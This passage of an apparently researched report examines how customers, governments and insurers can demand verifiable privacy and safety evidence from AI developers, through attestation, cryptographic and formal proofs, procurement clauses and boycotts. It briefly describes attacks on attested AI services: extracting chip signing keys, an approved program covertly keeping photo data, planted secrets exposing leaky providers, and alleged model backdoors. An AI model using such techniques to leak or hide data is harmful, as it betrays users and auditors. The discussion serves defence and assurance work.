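Apple also made the original servers' chips and, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), "effectively owns the attestation keys". This partly changed in June 2026, when Apple began to run part of the service in Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak data there need attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer could not by itself vouch for a false fingerprint. Apple still decides which software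 its devices accept.

Software checks also cannot show whether someone tampered with a server before it was switched on. Apple therefore pays for an independent audit of how it sets up and protects the machines, and publishes a new report every quarter. Apple states that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) shows how an approved program could misuse data. In an experiment, the researchers built a small imitation of a photo service that Apple runs on Private Cloud Compute and gave it two programs, both listed in the approved log. The programs passed the same checks and returned identical copies of 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly.

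Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. Their imitation did not reproduce Apple's servers, which make stored data unreadable whenever they restart. An expert who read the second program could also have found the hidden copying. The phone cannot detect it, because it checks only that a program is in the log.

### Can someone break the protected hardware?

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware. In 2025 several academic teams did this by attaching inexpensive equipment to servers with Intel or AMD chips. Someone who obtained a chip's signing key could make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one.

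These attacks require physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has and a remote hacker does not. Attestation therefore protects better against hackers, curious employees and careless record-keeping than against an operator determined to cheat.

Apple tries to limit the damage from such an attack by inspecting and sealing its servers, and by letting only a few of them decrypt any given request. If 10 of 1,000 servers could decrypt each request, an attacker who controlled one server could read about 1% of requests, and could not choose whose requests they were. A smaller AI company that rents its servers would find it harder to cheat this way without the cloud provider's help.

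### Who offers attested AI, and at what cost?

In late 2026 consumers could get attested AI mainly through features on their phones and computers, while businesses had more choice.

| Service | Who can use it | Stage | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Owners of recent Apple devices | Announced in 2024, now in wide use | Free |
| Google Private AI Compute | Consumers | Launched in November 2025 | Comes with some phone features |
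| Cohere Model Vault | Businesses | Attestation added in September 2026 | No extra charge |
| OpenAI Private Inference | A few business customers | Testing began in November 2026 | Not announced |

MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) covered the launch of Google's consumer service. Google now plans to add a memory that carries over between users' devices, according to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). A service with a memory cannot promise to delete everything after each answer, so its users would need evidence about who can open the stored data.

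Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says its hardware prevents both its own staff and the cloud provider from seeing customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish the software so that auditors can check whether it records or leaks anything. Until then, customers can verify which program is running but have less evidence about what that program does.

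OpenAI's pilot is for businesses that want to use its most powerful models on sensitive data, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a similar design, which it describes as early research. Anthropic takes a different approach with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep a business's records in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. ifeng's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data traffic. Storing records this way gives customers control over them, but does not by itself prove which program reads a prompt.

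Protected hardware seems to slow AI models only slightly. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) promise "minimal performance impact" from the protected machines that Google rents to businesses, but they work for Google. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for larger models. Some of these researchers worked for Phala, which sells attested AI, so they also had an interest in a low figure. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs on hardware anyone can buy, so a company does not have to design its own chips as Apple did.

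Attestation does not make a provider trustworthy in every other respect. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that one was apparently Phala, which uses protected hardware. Providers that use such hardware together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three disconnections is more than their share, but three cases are too few to show a pattern. The disconnection also doesn't show that anyone defeated the attestation, because a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected server, for example if a reseller handles it first.

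### Two other kinds of proof

A company can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. It first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. For each answer, it then runs an extra calculation whose result anyone can check without seeing the parameters. Customers could use this proof to find out whether the company had quietly substituted a cheaper model, and auditors could use it to check that the public is getting the model they tested. The proof does not depend on a chip's secret key, but it does not show who else read the conversation.

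These proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That model was small even then, and running it normally takes seconds. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a million answers would take one machine more than 28 years. Researchers have since found faster methods.

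An auditor could get most of the benefit by checking a small sample. Suppose Larkspur secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. If the auditor picks 100 answers at random and demands proofs, there is a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) that the sample includes at least one answer Larkspur cannot prove. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 25 hours. Larkspur would have to commit to a record of its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

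A machine-checked proof can show how a program behaves on every possible input, whereas a tester can usually try only some of them. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. A programmer can instead write a logical argument that the program never fails, and a computer can check every step.

Writing such proofs used to take too long for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years on proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the software first. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory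 error on any input up to a fixed size.

A program that never crashes could still copy every conversation, so it matters which property someone proves. Attested services would benefit most from a proof that the program sends a conversation nowhere except back to the customer. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, applies machine-checked proofs to this kind of promise. ("ZDR" stands for zero data retention, a promise not to keep customers' data.)

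### What would customers still not know?

Each kind of evidence leaves a question that another can help answer.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote attestation | Which program ran and who could read the data | What that program does with the data |
| Cryptographic proof of an answer | That a stated model produced it | Who else read the conversation |
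| Machine-checked proof | That a program has a precisely defined property | Whether the service runs that program |

Even if Larkspur provided all three, its customers would not know whether the model was safe or how Larkspur had trained it. Attestation covers only participating servers, so an auditor would have to look for any undisclosed models running elsewhere.

Proving mathematically that the model is safe would be much harder than proving that a program deletes data. Programmers can define deleting a file precisely, but nobody has a precise definition of an answer that helps a criminal. For example, the same explanation of a software flaw may help one person repair a system and another attack it.

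### Could privacy customers pay for safety tools?

Business customers have created most of the demand for these tools. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Kerner relays reports from September that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its retention policy. Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the same month. It may have already planned them, but it had a strong commercial reason to offer them.

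OpenAI used the issue to compete. In August, it said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it had heard "loud and clear" that customers wanted predictable protection for their data. Banks, hospitals and companies with valuable research benefit directly from keeping their own secrets, so they are much less tempted to free-ride than when they are asked to pay for the safety of strangers.

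Privacy can conflict with safety, because a company that cannot see what its customers are doing may miss someone who is planning an attack. OpenAI proposes to address this with Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's conversations. OpenAI's staff learn the type of problem and how serious it is, but do not see the conversations unless the customer shares them. With attestation, outsiders could in principle check that the company had applied such a filter to every request, but they would still need to test whether the filter works.

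Anthropic suggests that the same hardware could block a model from running until a safety filter had approved the request. It could also keep the model's parameters encrypted, which would make them harder to steal. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a thief would then have to break the same protections that keep users' messages private. Anthropic is exploring a system in which other parties check the software and control some of the keys. An independent body could then withhold its key from software it had not approved. Kang mentions that safety auditors often have to trust AI companies not to keep the auditors' secret test questions, so they too would benefit from attested AI.

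Safety tools could cost much less to add for a company that has already built a private service. Suppose Larkspur spends $20 million a year on protected servers, a public log and tools for researchers, and more than recovers the cost from businesses that want privacy. Recording which safety filter handled each request might then cost another $1 million. Larkspur makes $144 in yearly profit per subscriber, so losing about 7,000 subscribers for a year would cost it as much as adding the record. If campaigners had to make Larkspur pay for the whole $21 million system, they would need almost 146,000 subscribers to leave.

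Much of this leaves out consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme does not cover ChatGPT's free or paid consumer plans. Subscribers could ask OpenAI to extend Private Inference to them once it works for businesses, and to publish the software so researchers can inspect it.

Customers who buy for privacy have little reason to pay for evidence about a company's secret models or its decisions about when to launch. They may care more about whether models are trained on their data. Kerner reports that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of a famous problem. A business worried about its own data might pay for proof that the data had stayed out of training. To provide that proof, an AI company would need a trustworthy record of everything it trained the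 model on, and safety auditors could use the same record.

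## Do businesses, governments and insurers have more leverage than consumers?

A company that buys AI for 10,000 employees at $30 each per month spends $3.6 million a year, as much as 15,000 subscribers on $20 monthly plans. The company can ask for an audit before it pays anything, without having to persuade 15,000 people to act together. But many large buyers find it harder to leave a developer than individual subscribers do.

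| Buyer | Typical yearly spending | Can it judge the evidence? | Can it change the contract? | Cost of leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber | $240 | Rarely | No | Low |
| Large business | Often millions of dollars | Yes, if it has security and legal staff | Often | High once its software depends on one model |
| Defence ministry | Up to hundreds of millions | Yes, and it can run its own tests | Yes, for all its suppliers at once | High for classified systems |
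| School district | Low, because much of the software is free | Seldom | Sometimes | High if its devices and lessons depend on one supplier |

If Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, keeps 60% of the $3.6 million as profit, it makes $2.16 million a year from this customer. A moderately deep audit starts at about $1 million, so keeping this one customer could make the audit worthwhile if Larkspur believed the customer would otherwise leave.

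Larkspur may not believe the customer's threat to leave if the customer has built its software around Larkspur's model. If rewriting the software would cost $2 million and the customer values the audit at less than that, the threat is a bluff. If the customer had kept its software compatible with a second model, switching might cost only $300,000. Customers have the most leverage before they sign a contract, because they have no software to rewrite.

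### How does a procurement condition work?

A large buyer often starts by publishing a tender, which invites suppliers to bid and states what they must provide. The buyer can reject any bid without an audit, or it can award points for one. If it awards points, a supplier can make up for a missing audit by cutting its price.

Suppose a hospital awards bids up to 60 points for price, 25 for quality and 15 for an audit. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. Larkspur bids $9 million without an audit, and an equally good rival bids $10 million with one. The rival gets 54 points for price and 15 for the audit, so it wins by nine points. If the hospital had moved ten points from the audit to price, Larkspur would have won by two.

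The contract then has to keep the condition in force after the sale. A clause might read:

> Every year the Supplier shall obtain an audit at AI Assurance Level 2 or higher from an auditor that the Buyer has approved and that does no other work for the Supplier. The Supplier shall give the Buyer the full report in confidence and publish a summary that lists what the auditor could not examine. It shall arrange a new check within 60 days of replacing a model. If the Supplier misses a deadline, or leaves a serious fault uncorrected for 90 days, the Buyer may withhold 10% of its fees. After a further 90 days the Buyer may end the contract without penalty, and the Supplier shall return the Buyer's data and continue the service for six months.

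The right to withhold fees matters because ending the contract might hurt the buyer as much as the supplier. On a $3.6 million contract, withholding 10% would cost Larkspur $30,000 a month and the buyer nothing, so Larkspur has more reason to take the threat seriously.

Larkspur would probably rather give all its customers the same audit report than let 500 of them send in their own inspectors. A buyer is therefore more likely to get what it wants if it asks for a recognised standard than if it invents its own.

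Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. They need the cloud company to put the same duty into its own contract with the developer. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause, and a small customer is unlikely to get one.

### Do business customers ask for audits?

Miles Brundage, who led the assurance-level proposal, has argued that commercial pressure could lead to audits. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he reasons that businesses might demand audits to be sure that models work as promised, insurers might require them before selling cover, and investors might want them before investing very large sums. Brundage runs a non-profit that campaigns for audits. Its donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain if insurers required them.

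Few buyers seem to be asking for independent assurance, which covers audits, tests and certificates. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, reports low demand in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*. It attributes this partly to unclear regulation and limited awareness, and does not think buyers are indifferent to risk. They are least likely to request monitoring after an AI system goes into use, when an agent could, for example, start deleting the wrong files.

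Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* lists regulation, liability and market expectations as drivers of demand. Regulation and liability come from legislatures and courts, so buyers' pressure may depend on the law more than Brundage's argument suggests. According to the report, demand should also grow as assurers get better. But assurers may hesitate to invest in better methods until they have more customers.

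*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), written for the AI insurance firm Armilla, similarly concludes that demand is well below where it needs to be. This is not independent confirmation, because an Armilla executive took part in the workshop behind the Partnership on AI report. But it still carries some weight, since a firm that sells AI insurance would normally prefer to tell clients that everyone else is already buying.

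The British government is more optimistic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thinks that figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. However, independent assurers make up a relatively small part of the market, so the total is a poor guide to how many buyers insist on an outside check.

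Buyers also need to agree on what to ask for. A 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that market incentives could replace formal regulation only if organisations created shared definitions and practices, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

The law requires some buyers to demand oversight of their suppliers. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. A bank that runs such a function on an AI model cannot accept the supplier's standard terms unless they include these rights. The same rule applies to its competitors, so the supplier cannot avoid the demand by selling to another EU bank.

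Businesses push hardest for protection of their own data, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to offer. Pressure from businesses is therefore likely to produce good evidence about security and privacy well before it produces an audit of an entire AI developer.

Investors have less leverage than their money suggests. When many of them want shares in a fast-growing developer, an investor who insists on an audit may lose out to one who does not. Investors also profit from early launches. They may gain leverage once a developer's shares trade publicly. Brundage suggests that a listed company without auditors could face lawsuits if something went wrong and its share price fell. But American securities law mainly punishes misleading statements, and a company that openly admits it has no auditor has not misled investors about that. Shareholders would have a stronger case against a company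 that had exaggerated what its auditors checked.

### What did fire insurers do?

Insurers helped create Underwriters Laboratories, one of the world's best-known product certifiers. In 1893 William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. Electric light was new, and faulty wiring started fires that insurers had to pay for. In 1894 local fire insurers backed a small laboratory where Merrill tested electrical materials. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901.

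The laboratory published lists of products that had passed its tests, and later inspected factories and let manufacturers use its label. Insurers and city inspectors relied on the lists, so a manufacturer whose switches were missing from them had trouble selling to anyone who wanted to insure a building. Manufacturers paid for the tests, as AI companies pay for audits. But the insurers who sponsored the laboratory lost money if it approved a dangerous switch, so it had a reason to be strict.

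An AI insurer could apply similar pressure. Suppose 100 businesses insure themselves against mistakes by Larkspur's model, and an audit would reduce expected claims by $30,000 a year for each. No single business would pay $1 million for the audit. An insurer that covered all 100 would save $3 million a year, so it could offer a discount to businesses that use audited models or refuse to cover those that use unaudited ones.

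AI is harder to insure than wiring because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying $20 million or more is only about 0.3%. If they all come from the same fault in one model, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million, but a $1 billion payout would bankrupt a small insurer.

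Insurers also limit how much they will pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. Partnership on AI expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability and calls it "not a ready-made lever" for assurance. Insurers need many of the standards and measurements that auditors are still developing.

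Some insurers refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policies for them, to exclude claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business that loses its cover may buy a specialist policy, whose insurer can ask for tests or a certificate first. The company behind AIUC-1 combines its certificate with insurance in this way. But if the business goes without insurance, the exclusion has removed an insurer that might have asked about its AI.

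### What does the US government ask AI suppliers for?

The US government already requires outside checks before buying some technology. Under its FedRAMP cloud security programme, a supplier has traditionally had to hire an accredited assessor before agencies could use its service. The Pentagon goes further with AI. It and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it spent 18 months being vetted for a top-secret clearance. Few private customers could get this much scrutiny of a developer, but the public does not learn from these checks what the testers found.

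In April 2025 the White House budget office gave civilian agencies instructions for buying AI, covering testing and monitoring, the use of government data for training, and ways to avoid dependence on one supplier. An executive order that July added political conditions, requiring language models bought by agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can show this partly by disclosing documents such as test results. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these conditions and didn't fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

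These rules show that a government can require disclosure and enforce it without a new statute, but also that the next administration could easily ask for something else. A supplier could find it very hard to prove that a chatbot is ideologically neutral, and an official who disliked its answers would have wide discretion to decide that it wasn't.

### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. He offered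 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

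The ban on contractors threatened to do far more damage than losing the Pentagon's own business. The $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about what 417,000 subscribers pay on $20-a-month plans. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It would take more than eight million such subscribers to bring in even $2 billion a year. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate, but over a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had already switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

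The Pentagon's supporters argue that an army cannot depend on a supplier that may object during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that military operations become uncertain when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the Pentagon did not trust the model, it could just stop buying it.

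In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a hearing first. The law the Pentagon relied on was meant for adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Lin called the ban on contractors a "secondary boycott", and the government conceded that it had no legal authority for it. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

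A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 the other way under a different law, passed in 2018 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the government did not have to show bad motives, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped how every new version behaved, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that Anthropic had lost the business for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

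Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticised the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

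On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

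The Pentagon's original memo claimed that Claude might contain hidden "backdoors" through which Anthropic could disable it during an operation. An independent inspector could have checked that claim before the dispute went to court, where the government largely abandoned it. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should decide which lawful uses were acceptable, which an audit could not have settled.

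The government's buying power therefore won it most of the changes it wanted, but not the last two. That power may also discourage other developers from making safety promises that outsiders can check, since a large customer can now punish a developer for publishing limits on how customers may use its model. The threat of a consumer boycott pushes developers toward such promises, as OpenAI found when it took the Pentagon contract.

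### What if the buyer cannot easily leave?

Even large customers may have little leverage, as Google showed in November 2026. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the company would turn off Search and its Gemini products for schoolchildren's accounts until school administrators turned them on. Search now includes AI features that schools cannot remove, so schools that want no AI must go without Google Search, as *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026) explains.

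The country's two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, had just restricted pupils' use of AI. Los Angeles had reportedly been using another company's software to block the AI summaries in Google's search results. Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, quotes Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, who called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its dominance to force AI into schools, according to Sunny K S, in *Accept AI or Lose Search?*

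Google said it intended to give schools more choice, but Downes (2026) comments in *Google responds to political backlash over removing search from schools* that this sounds like the opposite. Schools can easily keep Gemini off, since it will be off unless they ask for it, but they lose the option many of them wanted, which was ordinary search results without AI.

Schools pay nothing for Google Search, so they cannot threaten to withhold payment for it. They could switch search engines fairly easily, even on Google's own laptops, but replacing the laptops would be much harder. Constantin cites an estimate that Google's Chrome operating system ran on 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to American schools the previous year. A district that has trained its teachers on Google's software cannot replace everything just because it dislikes one feature.

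Google also risked losing schools' business. More than 540 of its employees and contractors signed a petition asking it to offer Search without AI, and warned that schools might end up "shutting out Google products altogether". Senator Ed Markey wrote to the company with questions. Merod found that opposition from district leaders and politicians was still growing on 1 December. Google plans to stop updating its Chrome operating system in 2034, so schools will eventually have to choose new devices, and their threat to leave will be most believable then.

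A better contract might have helped. Districts could require suppliers to give notice before adding AI to a product and to let schools turn it off without losing the rest of the product. One district might struggle to get these terms from Google alone, but American districts already share contract terms on pupils' privacy. Under the National Data Privacy Agreement, a company can agree to a standard contract with one district and offer the same terms to others in the state. Districts could add a clause on AI features or independent audits to such agreements.

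### What may buyers agree to do together?

American law gives consumers a lot of freedom to organise. In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand desegregation and the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the organisers to pay more than $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned that judgment and held that the First Amendment protects the nonviolent parts of a political boycott, so merchants could recover only the losses caused by violence.

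The protection is weaker for people who boycott for their own financial gain. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Subscribers who stop paying OpenAI until it accepts an audit look much more like the residents of Port Gibson, because they want a change in conduct that would also benefit other people.

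Businesses have to be more careful than consumers, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If ten banks agreed to buy AI only from audited developers, a court would probably weigh the benefits of the agreement against any harm to competition. The banks would be safer if they made up a small part of the market and used a standard open to every developer. They would be in serious trouble if they also fixed the prices they charged customers. They could avoid much of the risk by publishing a template contract clause and letting each bank decide separately whether to use it.

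A standard can be anticompetitive. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the steel conduit makers. Large AI developers could similarly favour an audit standard too expensive for new companies to meet. Buyers should therefore be wary of a standard that the largest sellers wrote.

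Insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let states pursue claims that insurers had threatened boycotts to force changes in standard liability policies. An insurer can decide on its own to require audits, but it would take a much greater legal risk if it joined others in refusing all business with insurers that did not require them.

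Some US states restrict boycotts by companies that want government contracts. Most of these laws protect Israel, and some protect fossil-fuel or gun companies. Arkansas, for example, required contractors to promise not to boycott Israel or else charge the state 20% less. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022, ruling that a refusal to buy is not in itself speech. A company would not normally break such a law by avoiding an AI developer that had no audit, but it might lose state contracts if it avoided the developer over its work for Israel.

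States can also use their own purchases as leverage, which could become important if Congress blocked them from regulating AI. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was really trying to regulate them. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency set labour terms for a project the agency was paying for. By the same reasoning, a state could probably still require an audit of the AI models it used in its own hospitals, depending on what Congress wrote. The state would have more trouble defending a refusal to buy anything from a developer that sold an unaudited model to someone else.
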